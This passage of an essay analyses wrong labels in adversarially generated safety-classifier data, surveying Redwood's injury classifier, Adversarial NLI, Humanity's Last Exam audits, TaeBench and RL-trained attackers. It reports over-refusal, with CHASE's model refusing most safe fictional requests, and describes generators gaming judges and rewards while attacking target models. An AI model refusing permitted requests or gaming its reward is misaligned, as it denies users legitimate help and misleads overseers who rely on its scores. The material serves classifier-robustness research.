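At this level of reliability, the result depends on a handful of labels. The four versions of the classifier missed four different snippets in total, and the researchers gave their own opinion of each. They considered only one clearly injurious, a line that mentions a character who has died. The original classifier missed that line and the final one caught it. The final classifier's two misses were both debatable. In one, somebody tells Logan that he "didn't look so good" the last time they met, which could mean that he was hurt or that he was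 drunk. In the other, a remark about remembering a past life implies that someone once died. The original and final classifiers each missed two snippets, but on a stricter reading of the labels, the original had one clear failure and the final one had none. A difference of one snippet is far too small to show an improvement, but it shows how much the failure rate depended on who decided the label.

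In the retrospective, which is more critical than the paper, dmz reports that the classifier had barely learned from the adversarial data. At an ordinary threshold of 0.5, it classified more than 99% of the tool-assisted validation rewrites as safe. dmz attributes this to small models that couldn't learn much from about 6,000 examples, and suspects that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise its attackers' style. Doubtful labels may also have contributed, but the experiment doesn't separate their effect from the others.

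The retrospective attributes the borderline examples to the team's own instructions, so the line about a clear "Yes" evidently had less influence than the live score and the order to lower it. dmz suggests rewarding severity and counting an injury only if the new sentence describes it vividly. The second change was meant to help study failures that require some skill from the model, and it would also have made labelling easier. Neither the snow forecast nor the remark about yesterday would qualify. However, the classifier would no longer have to recognise implied injuries, which some operators would want it to catch.

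### Paying only for confirmed errors

Redwood does not describe a bonus for snippets that other readers confirmed, but Nie and colleagues paid one in Adversarial NLI. Their figures show how much effect such a bonus has.

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of judging a statement against a passage. Writers saw three labels, "definitely correct", "definitely incorrect" and neither, with the probability the model gave each. If the model chose the wrong label, the writer explained why it might have failed, and two other people checked the label. If the two checkers disagreed, a third broke the tie. Writers earned a standard rate, plus a bonus for each model error that the checkers confirmed. The pay rose in later rounds as the work became harder.

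| Round | Claimed errors | Confirmed errors | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.68% | 18.33% | 62% |
| 2 | 16.59% | 8.07% | 49% |
| 3 | 17.47% | 8.60% | 49% |
| 3, Wikipedia passages only | 14.79% | 6.92% | 47% |

The first two columns of figures are percentages of all statements collected. The last row allows a fairer comparison because the first two rounds used only Wikipedia passages, while the third added news, fiction, speeches and other material. On Wikipedia passages alone, the confirmed share continued to fall slightly in the third round.

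Even with a bonus for confirmed errors, about half of the later claims failed the check. The rules for ending a job may help explain this. A job was complete as soon as the model disagreed with the target label, before anybody had checked the statement. Otherwise the writer had to keep trying until they ran out of attempts. If a doubtful statement "fooled" the model, the writer could lose the bonus, but they also avoided several more attempts, and the number they avoided grew as the model became stronger. The researchers don't test this explanation.

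If two checkers agreed with each other but not with the writer, their label replaced the writer's and the example went into the training set. If nobody agreed, the researchers discarded the example. Statements that the model had labelled correctly went into the training set unchecked. The writer and the model had already agreed on those labels, which reduced the risk of error.

The check seems to have worked well. About half of the claims were doubtful before it, but when an expert later examined 500 confirmed examples from each round, the expert flagged only 3% to 4% as ambiguous or as having a debatable label. The check took two or three extra readings per claim.

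Readers can agree on a label that a specialist would question. In one passage, a man answering a survey "gave all the information he felt comfortable sharing". The writer stated that he gave *some* of it, with the target label "definitely incorrect". The model labeled the statement "definitely correct", both checkers sided with the writer, and the example entered the data as a confirmed error. "Some" suggests "not all" in everyday conversation, but in logic anyone who gave all of the information also gave some of it, so the model was right. The checkers established how ordinary readers understand the sentence. Whether their label is the true one depends on which definition the developer meant to enforce.

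### Letting an expert decide

Hate speech is much closer to what a working safety classifier has to catch. *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2021) describes a dataset of about 40,000 texts, collected over four rounds in which trained annotators tried to mislead a hate-speech classifier. About 15,000 were small rewrites of other texts, some made to turn a hateful text into a harmless one or the reverse. When such a rewrite succeeded, the original text's label would be wrong for it. Other annotators checked the entries, and an expert settled disagreements.

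An expert can apply one definition consistently, but a majority of the annotators working on a given day may not. Redwood gave its own researchers much the same role by ranking staff labels above the others. In both projects, though, the expert's authority depended on someone else noticing a problem. If two annotators misread a slur in the same way, no disagreement would send the text to the expert. In Redwood's training data, a snippet with a single label could reach a staff member only through an audit or by chance.

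An expert's ruling also hides the disagreement that prompted it, unless the project keeps the annotators' individual answers. Without them, the label on an ambiguous text that the expert called hateful looks as certain as the label on an open threat.

### A prize for stumping the models

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult questions across many academic subjects. A $500,000 prize pool attracted questions from experts, and a question had to stump leading language models to be accepted. No classifier was involved, but the incentive has the same weakness as a reward for claimed successes, because a model that gets a question right appears to have failed it if the expert's official answer is wrong.

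Reviewers examined the questions, but the organisers didn't expect them to verify a worked solution if this would take more than five minutes. The limit made a large project manageable, but it also meant that reviewers didn't have to fully check the long, specialised solutions, where errors are hardest to see.

On July 23, 2025, FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for scientific research, published an audit of the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It found that the answers to about 29% (±3.7 percentage points) of the text-only questions directly conflicted with peer-reviewed research. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the audit combined human review with AI analysis, and FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

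The organisers then ran their own audits. Phan and colleagues put the rate of expert disagreement with the official answers at 15.4% overall and 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to count against an answer. Much of the gap between the organisers' figures and FutureHouse's may therefore come from the rule for rejecting an answer, and less from disagreement about the chemistry. The organisers also plan a continually updated version of the benchmark, HLE-Rolling.

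The most thorough correction so far is *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Alibaba. Outside specialists judged each question and its official answer, and several language models attempted each question eight times. In-house experts then weighed both kinds of evidence. For questions that looked repairable, two independent teams proposed corrections, and the in-house experts chose or combined them.

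Only 668 of the 2,500 questions passed unchanged. The researchers revised and certified 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many revisions repaired only the worked solution, which doesn't affect a model's score, so not all of the other 73% had wrong answers.

The published scores allow a better estimate. On the text-only questions, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 9.95 percentage points after the corrections. On the subset where the researchers had changed the question or the answer, it rose by 38.04 points. If the whole rise came from that subset, it makes up about 26% of the text-only questions (9.95 / 38.04). Gemini 3 Pro's scores give the same figure. The estimate is rough because some changes only fixed notation, and the uncertain group may contain unconfirmed errors. It falls between the organisers' 15.4% for the whole exam and FutureHouse's 29% for two subjects.

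The higher scores alone don't prove that the corrections are right. The researchers used models' answers to help find suspicious questions, and sometimes to suggest repairs, so the process may favour answers that models tend to give. Human experts made the final decisions, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

One correction concerns speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a draft model propose words that a target model accepts or rejects. The question was how often the target accepts a proposal if the same model plays both parts. The official answer was less than 100% of the time, because the hardware computes the two passes slightly differently. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, reasoning that the question was about the algorithm. The correction is sensible, but an engineer who has watched real systems could defend the original, so even in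 a technical subject an answer marked wrong may be right for a slightly different question.

The experts could also reach a verdict more often in some subjects than in others. Among the questions that didn't pass unchanged, the researchers judged 36.8% of the mathematics answers and 38.2% of the biology and medicine answers to be wrong. In physics, engineering and the humanities, they left roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the answers as uncertain. More checking of the same kind would probably correct many of the mathematics answers but might correct few in the humanities.

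### Rewards and checks compared

| Material | What writers were paid or told to do | Check on the label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury snippets from scratch | Score below 0.05 and believe the snippet injurious | Separate labellers | 46% injurious |
| Injury snippets, tool-assisted | Lower the score but keep a clear "Yes", with feedback | Separate labellers | "Yes" rose from 40% to 70% |
| Language inference | Fool the model, with a bonus if others confirm it | Two checkers and a tie-breaker | Confirmed share fell from 62% to 49% |
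| Hate speech | Mislead the classifier | Other annotators, then an expert | Expert ruling on disputed texts |
| Exam questions | Stump leading models, with prizes | Expert review, without long solutions | 15% to 29% of accepted answers disputed |

The percentages were measured at different stages, so they can't be ranked against each other. Those for injuries and language inference describe what writers submitted, before anyone removed the failures. The exam figures describe questions that had already passed review, so they measure the errors that review missed. The comparable figure for language inference is the 3% to 4% that an expert flagged after confirmation, although judging a sentence about a short passage is far easier than checking a research-level chemistry answer.

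The projects that collected the tool-assisted snippets and the language-inference statements both switched to a stronger model along the way, which should lower the confirmed share. The share fell in language inference but rose on the injury task. Redwood showed its writers how other people had read their work and tracked each writer's record. The language-inference writers got a bonus when the checkers agreed with them, but the researchers don't describe showing them the checkers' labels. Writers can learn from a lost bonus that something was wrong with a statement, but if they see the labels, they can also learn which snippets other readers found unclear and where those readers draw the line.

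Other differences could also explain the contrast. The injury task began with snippets that were already injurious, its writers were a small and carefully chosen group, and they started at 40%, which left them more room to improve. Writers learned from the feedback which side of the boundary their snippets were on, but the snippets still crowded near it because the live score continued to reward writers for staying close.

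## What happens when the generator is itself a model?

A language model can write attacks much faster than a contractor can, but people can't label them any faster. If a project has a million machine-written examples, most of the labels have to come from something other than human review, such as the seed text, the generator's instructions or another model's judgement. If the developer also trains the generator on a reward that depends on those labels, the generator can learn to exploit errors in them.

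### Labels copied from the seed

Copying a snippet's label to its paraphrases can produce wrong labels. Redwood used GPT-3 to paraphrase all of its handwritten snippets, including those that labellers had judged harmless. The share with injuries fell from 46% among the originals to 21% among the paraphrases. If each original produced about the same number of paraphrases, at least 25% of the copied labels would have been wrong, including more than half of the "injurious" ones.

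The prompt gave GPT-3 four worked examples. One was meant to show how to paraphrase a passage while preserving the injury, but its paraphrase made the injury unclear. The original passage ends with a thrown blade killing a man. In the paraphrase, the man "deflected the incoming blade, but it was deadly all the same", and it is hard to tell whether anyone was hurt.

Ziegler and colleagues still benefited from GPT-3's paraphrases, even though people still decided the true labels. They think this is most likely because people judge snippets faster than they write them. The 12,514 paraphrases yielded about 2,600 injurious snippets, compared with about 690 from the handwritten set. Labellers had to read nearly five paraphrases to find each injurious one, but contractors using the word-replacement tool needed 13 to 22 minutes to produce each example.

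Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2025), in *TaeBench*, worked on a scale that ruled this out. The researchers, from Amazon Web Services, ran 25 automated attack methods on toxic comments from Wikipedia discussion pages and Twitter. The methods misspell words or swap them for similar ones until a toxicity classifier changes its answer. With F as the classifier, x as the original comment and x′ as the rewrite, an attack succeeds when

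F(x) = toxic and F(x′) = harmless.

This condition doesn't include an oracle, so a rewrite can meet it even if it really is harmless. The methods rely on limits to preserve the meaning. Those that produced two-thirds of the rewrites had to change fewer than 10% of the words and score above 0.84 on an automatic measure of similarity to the original.

The attacks produced 936,742 rewrites. People judged a random sample of 200 and found 88.5% toxic, so roughly one copied label in nine was wrong. In one good rewrite, "imbecile" became "knucklehead". In a bad one, the "incompetent idiots running Seattle and this state" became "capable geeks".

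Copying the original label worked better here than in TCAB, where only 67.6% of attacked texts kept theirs. The kinds of change may explain part of the difference, since a misspelled insult is usually still an insult, and a comment with several insults can lose one and remain toxic.

### What filtering removed

The researchers then filtered the rewrites in four steps. After each step, three people judged a new sample of 200, and a fourth settled any disagreements.

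| Step | Rewrites left | Judged toxic | Judged natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 936,742 | 88.5% | 79.6% |
| Remove duplicates | 475,248 | 88.8% | 81.6% |
| Remove poor grammar | 425,048 | 88.7% | 80.9% |
| Remove unnatural text | 401,782 | 88.0% | 85.3% |
| Remove text not confirmed as toxic by two models | 264,672 | 94.2% | 86.0% |

The first three steps removed more than half of the rewrites but barely changed the share that were toxic. We would expect this, because the sentence about capable geeks is unique, grammatical and fairly natural. A developer who checks only whether synthetic text reads well will learn almost nothing about whether its labels are right.

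Only the last step checked the label. It used a general language model given five worked examples and a toxicity classifier that the researchers had trained on about 2,600 rewrites labelled by people. A rewrite stayed in the dataset only if both models classified it as toxic. The toxic share rose by about six percentage points, but with samples of 200, the margin of error on that rise is nearly as large.

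The step also discarded many correctly labeled rewrites. If the sampled percentages hold for the full dataset, about 353,000 of the 401,782 rewrites that entered the step were toxic, as were about 249,000 of the 264,672 that survived. The models therefore discarded about 104,000 toxic rewrites to remove about 33,000 harmless ones. Roughly three-quarters of the discarded rewrites had the right label, though allowing for sampling error, the share could be anywhere from about 60% to 90%.

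Some of that loss probably comes from differing definitions. The people applied a broad definition that included sexual material, threats and propaganda, while the language model was asked whether the text contained "rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language". A polite request for sexual material could count as toxic under the first definition but not the second.

Requiring two models to agree makes the data cleaner partly by removing harder examples, including any attack that fools either model. This may be the more important loss, because those attacks may be the ones that a new classifier most needs to see.

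### Training on filtered and unfiltered rewrites

Zhu and colleagues trained two classifiers, DistilBERT and detoxify, on ordinary Wikipedia comments with and without the rewrites. They used equal numbers of filtered and unfiltered rewrites, so the amount of data couldn't explain any difference between the two. They also attacked harmless comments to make the classifiers flag them, and added about 1,500 of these rewrites to one version of the filtered training set. In a final version, they repeated the harmless rewrites to balance the toxic ones.

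| Added to the ordinary comments | DistilBERT: toxic missed | DistilBERT: harmless flagged | detoxify: toxic missed | detoxify: harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 56.4% | 54.3% | 1.6% |
| Unfiltered toxic rewrites | 16.6% | 76.3% | 22.9% | 23.8% |
| Filtered toxic rewrites | 14.6% | 75.1% | 23.3% | 23.0% |
| Filtered, plus harmless rewrites | 12.7% | 65.5% | 22.8% | 20.6% |
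| Filtered, with harmless rewrites repeated | 16.3% | 53.0% | 22.9% | 4.0% |

All these rates come from attacked text, so they are far higher than they would be on ordinary comments. Judging by the sample, about 6% of the test rewrites labeled toxic were probably harmless, so even a perfect classifier would appear to miss a few.

The rewrites made both classifiers much harder to fool, whether or not the researchers had filtered them. Filtering reduced DistilBERT's misses by two points, but detoxify did very slightly better with the unfiltered data. The paper describes the filtered data as the better choice for both, which the detoxify figures don't support. On ordinary comments, filtering recovered about half of the small loss in DistilBERT's F1 score and less of detoxify's. (F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are toxic with the share of toxic texts that are flagged.)

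The experiment is only a weak test of how much wrong labels matter. Filtering reduced the share of wrong labels from about 11% to 6%, so the experiment compares two fairly low rates. The filtering also removed duplicates and awkward text, and any of these changes could have affected the results.

Adding toxic rewrites raised detoxify's false positive rate from 1.6% to about 23%, and filtering made almost no difference, so wrong labels can't be the main cause. A more likely cause is that the training data contained almost 200,000 rewrites, all labelled toxic, and no harmless rewrites made in a similar way. A classifier can do well on this data by treating signs of rewriting as signs of toxicity. Adding harmless rewrites and repeating them in the training data lowered the rate to 4.0%, with almost no increase in missed attacks. However, the harmless test rewrites came from the same attack methods,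 so the improvement may be smaller on other kinds of text.

Even with correct labels, a classifier can learn to judge text by its style if most examples in that style have the same label. A generator rewarded only for harmful text that passes as safe will tend to produce this kind of data, even if an oracle checks every example.

### Rewarding disagreement

The attack methods in TaeBench follow fixed procedures. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the generator writes many texts, a program scores each one, and training makes high-scoring texts more likely. The score therefore determines what the generator learns to write.

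Redwood tried using a model as the generator before settling on human writers, but no program could determine whether a snippet described an injury. Ziegler and colleagues argue that a language model can't solve this by being more accurate than the best classifier, because the developer could then extract its knowledge and use it as the new best classifier. The argument is strongest when the classifier is as capable as any model available. A company that needs a small, fast filter can still use labels from a large model that is too expensive to run on everything, and that model would fit the definition of an oracle if its labels were good enough.

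As a substitute, the team trained two classifiers on somewhat different data and rewarded the generator for snippets on which they disagreed sharply. At least one classifier is probably wrong about such a snippet, but the reward doesn't depend on which one. Suppose the first classifier calls a snippet injurious and the second calls it harmless. The team wants cases where the second has missed a real injury, but the generator earns the same reward if there is no injury and the first has raised a false alarm.

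In practice, the result was often a false alarm, perhaps because false alarms were much easier to find than misses. At their strict thresholds, Redwood's later classifiers wrongly flagged about a quarter of harmless snippets in the ordinary test set but missed almost no injurious ones. The generator's output also became repetitive, and the team dropped the approach without collecting careful measurements.

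The false alarms had some use, since a classifier can learn from harmless text that it wrongly blocks. But somebody has to read each snippet to find out which classifier was wrong. A developer who assumed that every disagreement was a missed injury would have mislabelled much of this text.

### Rewarding the classifier's loss

*Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues, 2025) describes what happens if the label comes from the generator's instructions. The researchers, at Apple, asked a generator to write safe or unsafe requests and rewarded it according to a small safety classifier's loss, which measures how badly the classifier predicted the label. The behaviour they report makes sense if that label was the one requested in the prompt.

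Suppose the prompt asks for a safe request and the generator writes one. If the classifier gives it a 95% chance of being safe, the loss is −log₂ 0.95, or about 0.07 bits. Now suppose the generator writes an unsafe request instead. The classifier correctly gives it only a 5% chance of being safe, but the recorded label is still "safe". The loss is then −log₂ 0.05, or about 4.3 bits, so the generator gets almost 60 times as much reward as it would for following the prompt.

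Improving the classifier makes this worse. If it gives the correct answer a 99% chance in both cases, the reward is about 0.01 bits for obeying and 6.6 bits for disobeying, which is more than 450 times as much. Li and Michael's correction for ambiguous text wouldn't help, because it assumes the labels come from people who have read the text.

The generator learned to do this. When the researchers read its output, they found unsafe text for safe prompts and safe text for unsafe ones. In a milder version of the problem, R-Zero's own labels for its mathematics questions became less accurate as training continued.

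Some of the reversed text may have been borderline. The paper's examples of "safe" output include a request for a history presentation on the causes of mass shootings in the United States. Many policies would allow that, so the label "safe" may be correct even though a classifier could flag the topic. Such an example is useful, but somebody again has to read it to tell it apart from an unsafe request with the wrong label.

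The researchers used each version of the generator to write 10,000 examples, trained the classifier on them, and tested it on ToxicChat, a collection of real requests to a chatbot. The last column of the table summarises how well the classifier performed across all thresholds.

| Source of the new examples | F1 | Score across thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| No new examples | 0.686 | 0.737 |
| Generator trained to imitate hard examples | 0.572 | 0.783 |
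| One round of reward training added | 0.566 | 0.776 |
| Two rounds of reward training added | 0.470 | 0.694 |

Training the classifier on the imitating generator's examples improved its score across thresholds but lowered its F1, which can happen if it ranks texts better but its usual threshold is no longer suitable. One round of reward training changed little, but after the second, both scores were clearly worse. Many reversed labels could have caused this, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the labels from that of other changes in the text. The researchers used the classifier trained on the imitating generator's examples for their wider tests, so those results don't show a benefit from the reward.

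A separate failure occurred with reinforcement learning methods that put looser limits on how far the generator could move from its starting point. The generator's output degenerated into strings of "and and and", rows of hash marks and repeated comments about code being "good enough for now". A person can spot this immediately, but the reversed labels are harder to notice because the text looks normal.

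Ilin and colleagues also describe two ways to clean synthetic data. In the first, several language models vote on each example. One labelled "unsafe" stays only if the models also classify it as unsafe, while one labelled "safe" stays unless they confidently disagree. The vote is therefore stricter about "unsafe" labels, which an attacker has the most reason to fake. The second method discards the 20% of examples with the highest loss as likely outliers, then keeps only the remaining examples that are harder than average. In data from an adversary, though, a fixed cut removes some of the best attacks along with the wrong labels.

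### When the reward rises and the purpose disappears

Many recent systems reward the generator for the answer it gets from another model, called the target. The generator rewrites a harmful request, the target answers the rewrite, and a judge model decides whether the answer is unsafe. This looks safer than copying a label because a model has examined the result.

*Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how relying on a judge's score can fail. EvoSafety, the system it describes, trains an attacker and a small defence model in turn. When the judge's score was the only reward, the score kept rising while the attacker's rewrites lost the purpose of the original requests. One request sought somebody's social security number, but its final rewrite contained only rules for formatting an answer.

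The researchers think the attacker had learned quirks of the judge model, which kept giving high scores even when the target wasn't reliably saying anything harmful. If so, the record would contain two wrong labels. The rewrite would be labeled a harmful request because of its seed, and the answer would be labeled unsafe because of the judge. A developer watching only the reward would think the attacker was improving.

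The same judge model also scores the finished system, so the final results are less informative about this problem, because an evaluation can't reveal a quirk it shares with the training reward. Using a second judge or having people read a sample would be a better test.

To keep the attacker's rewrites close to the original request, EvoSafety gives the attacker the judge's score only if an automatic measure finds the rewrite similar enough to that request, and zero otherwise. Earlier systems compared the target's answer with the request, so they had to run the target on every rewrite first. Comparing the rewrite itself takes less compute.

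The measure converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with related meanings usually point in similar directions. Let φ(x) be the embedding of the original request and φ(p) that of the rewrite. The gate uses the similarity φ(x) · φ(p), which is highest when the two point the same way. What the researchers want to know, however, is how similar the target's answer will be to the request. If small changes in the rewrite produce roughly proportional changes in the average answer, the expected similarity is approximately

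(Wᵀφ(x)) · φ(p) + c,

where the matrix W describes how changes in the rewrite carry over to the answer, and c doesn't depend on the rewrite. The two measures favour the same rewrites if Wᵀφ(x) points in roughly the same direction as φ(x). Nothing guarantees this, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. They present the derivation as a reason to try the cheaper measure, and they use measured correlations to judge how well it works.

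Even a perfect prediction of similarity wouldn't determine the label. "How do thieves steal puppies?" and "How do I stop thieves stealing my puppy?" are about the same subject and share most of their words, but their purposes are opposed. A well-disguised request may keep its purpose while looking nothing like the original. The gate would let through rewrites that change the purpose and reject some of the attacks that a classifier most needs to learn.

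TaeBench gives a rough idea of how often similarity limits fail. Most of its rewrites had to pass such a limit, but about one in nine of all the rewrites was no longer toxic. EvoSafety uses different measures and different kinds of rewrite, so its rate could be higher or lower. The gate should at least catch cases as extreme as the formatting rules, which have almost nothing in common with a request for a social security number.

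### Multiplying by an intent score

Another repair asks a judge model directly whether the original purpose survived. Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, multiply two scores to get the attacker's reward:

reward = bypass score × intent score.

The bypass score is zero if the target refuses. Otherwise, the more specific and convincing the target's answer, the higher the score. The intent score, from 0 to 1, measures how fully the answer provides what the original request asked for.

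Multiplying the scores prevents a high score on one measure from making up for a zero on the other. Suppose one rewrite gets a fluent, detailed answer but has completely lost its purpose, so it scores 0.9 for bypass and 0 for intent. Another keeps some of its purpose but gets a weaker answer, scoring 0.3 for bypass and 0.5 for intent. Averaging gives them 0.45 and 0.40, so the attacker would learn to abandon the purpose. Multiplying gives them 0 and 0.15, so the second rewrite ranks higher.

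The reward is now only as reliable as the intent score. To test the judge, three of the researchers rated 100 pairs of requests and answers on a scale from 0 (complete refusal) to 5 (complete fulfilment). Some pairs were difficult to rate, such as a request for an explanation of an ethnic stereotype about alcoholism that received a neutral definition of alcoholism, which they scored 2, 1 and 2. The judge's scores correlated closely with their average ratings (0.84).

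Agreement among the three people was more modest. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, was 0.47, 0.48 and 0.70 for the three pairs of raters. The test answers came from an untrained base model, people and artificial examples. None came from an attacker that had learned over thousands of attempts what the judge rewards, and EvoSafety's judge appears to have failed against that kind of attacker. A fairer test would have people rate the trained attacker's highest-scoring output.

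Markasserithodi and colleagues say their reward eliminates intent drift. Their main comparison changes the source of the attacks, not the reward, so it doesn't show how much the intent score contributed. The results over three rounds do show why a developer needs a measure of quality.

| Round | Attacks not refused | Average harm score, counting refusals as zero | Average harm score of attacks not refused |
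|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 62% | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 76% | 0.22 | 0.29 |

The last column is the average harm score divided by the share of attacks not refused. As the target became harder to attack, the attacker got past it more often, but the typical success became less than a third as harmful. Someone who counted only bypasses would wrongly conclude that the attacks were improving. The intent score was supposed to discourage these weak successes, which resemble the milder injuries that Redwood's contractors wrote against its later classifiers.

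### Judging the request by its answer

The intent score in CHASE rates the answer, which is reasonable when the aim is to train a model to refuse. A safety classifier that screens requests needs a label for the request itself, and the two can differ because a harmless request can receive a harmful answer. If somebody asks for a story about a locksmith and the target includes instructions for breaking into a house, the request is still harmless. Labelling it "harmful" would teach a classifier to block requests for stories about locksmiths.

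*Secure Tug-of-War (SecTOW)* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has to infer labels in this way because its attacker writes new, unlabeled questions about images, some from harmless datasets. A separate safety model judges the target's answers. If at least half of several attempts at a question produce an unsafe answer, the question is added to the training data as one the target should refuse.

Repeating the attempt removes questions that succeeded by luck, but not questions that succeed because the safety model makes the same mistake every time, or harmless questions that the target regularly answers badly. Dai and colleagues limit the damage by adding an equal number of ordinary questions that the model should answer.

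CHASE suggests that training on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests may not be enough to keep a model from refusing safe ones. Its final training stage balanced the two, and the finished model refused none of 100 ordinary requests. But on XSTest, which mixes 250 safe requests that resemble harmful ones with 200 unsafe requests, the model answered only 44% of the safe ones. It answered 76% of the safe requests for definitions but only 8% of those set in safe contexts such as games and fiction.

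CHASE reports that its attacker had come to rely on fictional settings, so the model learned to refuse them. The paper considers this an acceptable trade-off because many real attacks use such settings. We would also expect this result if most of the fictional requests in the training data were labelled "refuse" while the harmless half consisted of everyday instructions. TaeBench addressed this problem by including harmless text that had been through the same rewriting process. For CHASE, that would mean adding harmless requests with fictional settings, each with a label that somebody had checked.

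### Requiring the output to match its category

Image generators offer a cleaner way to test whether better labels help. In *Generating Risky Samples with Conformity Constraints via Diffusion Models* (2026), Yu, Zou and colleagues generate pictures that belong to a given category but that a classifier gets wrong. Earlier methods also aimed for pictures the classifier would get wrong, but those pictures often didn't belong to the intended category. A picture intended as a cat could end up looking more like a tiger, so a classifier that called it a tiger would be right.

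Their method, RiskyDiff, adjusts the picture at each step to increase

ℓ(f(x), y) + λ h(x) · t.

Here ℓ is the classifier's loss on picture x for the intended category y. The second part measures how well the picture's embedding h(x) matches t, the embedding of the category's name, and λ sets the weight of this match. The generator also starts from an embedding typical of real pictures in the category, which also helps keep it drawing cats.

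The researchers then added the pictures to the training data of image classifiers. On the NICO++ dataset, they tested four classifiers on new pictures from the same settings as the training data. Pictures from two earlier methods lowered the average accuracy of all four by about 1 to 5 percentage points. Pictures from RiskyDiff raised it by about 2 to 3 points. On another dataset, CIFAR-100, the earlier methods had mixed effects, while RiskyDiff improved all four classifiers by 0.7 to 1.5 points.

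They take the losses as evidence that the earlier methods introduced wrong labels. That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because RiskyDiff's pictures also looked more like the real pictures that the classifiers got wrong. Having people count the mislabelled pictures from each method would separate the two explanations.

RiskyDiff assumes that a model can recognise the category even when the classifier under attack can't. This is reasonable for cats, which have a typical appearance and an obvious name. But "harmful" covers threats, fraud, instructions for making weapons and much else, and a single word can determine whether a sentence belongs in the category. Matching text to the word "harmful" would probably favour text that sounds alarming, which a safety classifier already catches.

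### Sorting by correctness and quality

Yu and colleagues, the separate team that built the Chinese-language classifier CHILLGuard, train their generator to prefer one rewrite over another in a pair, rather than giving it a numerical reward. The generator first writes four rewrites of each seed. The classifier labels each rewrite, and the generator rates the rewrite's quality from 1 to 5. The researchers then sort the rewrites into four groups.

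| | Quality 3 to 5 | Quality 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier contradicts the recorded label | Most preferred | Preferred only over good rewrites that the classifier gets right |
| Classifier agrees with the recorded label | Rejected | Rejected only in favour of good rewrites that fool the classifier |

They leave out pairs of poor rewrites in which only one fools the classifier, because they expect such pairs to add noise. The quality rating should also discourage the meaningless strings that appeared in the Apple experiment.

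Neither precaution checks the label. The paper's sorting rule compares the classifier's answer with a "ground-truth" label, so the result depends on where that label comes from. Suppose a rewrite inherits its label from the seed. If a well-written rewrite of a harmful seed has lost the harmful meaning and the classifier correctly passes it, the rule counts that as an error and puts the rewrite in the most preferred group. The generator would then learn to produce more rewrites like it. If the label instead comes from a new vote by several models, as it did for CHILLGuard's original training data, the generator would learn to write texts that the voting models mislabel.

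The trained classifier improved. For the largest version, the overall F1 score on the team's own test set rose from 78.9 with the original data to 84.4 after one round of rewrites and 89.8 after the second. The smallest version shows that more rewrites don't always help. Its score rose from 63.8 to 77.4 in the first round, but fell to 72.6 in the second when the team trained the generator with a standard preference method. With the team's own method, which adjusts how strongly the generator learns according to how well it already separates the pairs, the score in that round reached 82.7.

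These gains make it unlikely that wrong labels overwhelmed the useful examples. They don't show how many labels were wrong, partly because the test set went through the same model vote as the original training data. If the voting models share a mistake, a classifier that learns that mistake will score better on the test.

Judging each rewrite afresh before the sorting would fix the main weakness. The most urgent rewrites to check are those where the classifier's output differs from the recorded label, since the generator learns to imitate them. Checking only those would still miss some errors. If an insult has become a compliment but the classifier still labels it an insult, its output matches the outdated label, so the rewrite counts as a failed attack even though it has exposed a real false positive.

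## How much do wrong labels harm the trained classifier?

A classifier can learn well from data in which a fifth of the labels are wrong, if the errors are random. But in adversarial training the errors cluster on particular kinds of text, and most of them mark harmless text as harmful, so even a modest number can change what the classifier blocks.

### Random errors mostly cost data

*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) studies a labeller who reverses each label with the same probability η. It illustrates this with a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers from searches that sometimes give the wrong answer.

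Take a candidate rule that is wrong on a share d of all texts. It disagrees with a recorded label if the rule is wrong and the label is right, or the other way round, so its rate of disagreement is

d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η).

A perfect rule (d = 0) still disagrees with a share η of the labels. If η is 10%, the perfect rule disagrees with 10% of the labels, and a rule that is wrong on 5% of texts disagrees with 14%. If η is 30%, the perfect rule disagrees with 30% and the other rule with 32%. The perfect rule still fits best, but its lead is proportional to 1 − 2η, so it shrinks as η rises.

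The sample needed to tell two rates apart grows with the inverse square of the gap between them. A pollster, for example, has to question four times as many people to halve the margin of error. Wrong labels at a rate η shrink the gap by a factor of 1 − 2η, so the data needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2η)².

| Labels flipped at random | Data needed, compared with no flips |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times |
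| 20% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 25 times |
| 45% | 100 times |

At 50%, the labels contain no information and no amount of data is enough.

A recent experiment on a safety classifier fits this well. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, trained a small guard on 127,465 labelled conversations and flipped some of the labels at random. The guard's average F1 score was 83.0 with no flips, 82.2 with 10%, 81.5 with 20% and 80.6 with 30%. By the formula, flipping 20% of the labels should do as much harm as removing 64% of the data. When Na removed 75% of the data and flipped nothing, the score was 81.4, almost the same as with 20% flipped. Repeated training runs differed by only about 0.3 points, so the drop is real, but a single comparison is only a rough check of the formula. It does suggest that the flips did so little damage because the guard had far more data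 than it needed. TaeBench's filtering is also in line with this, since it cut wrong labels from about 11% to 6% and barely changed the results.

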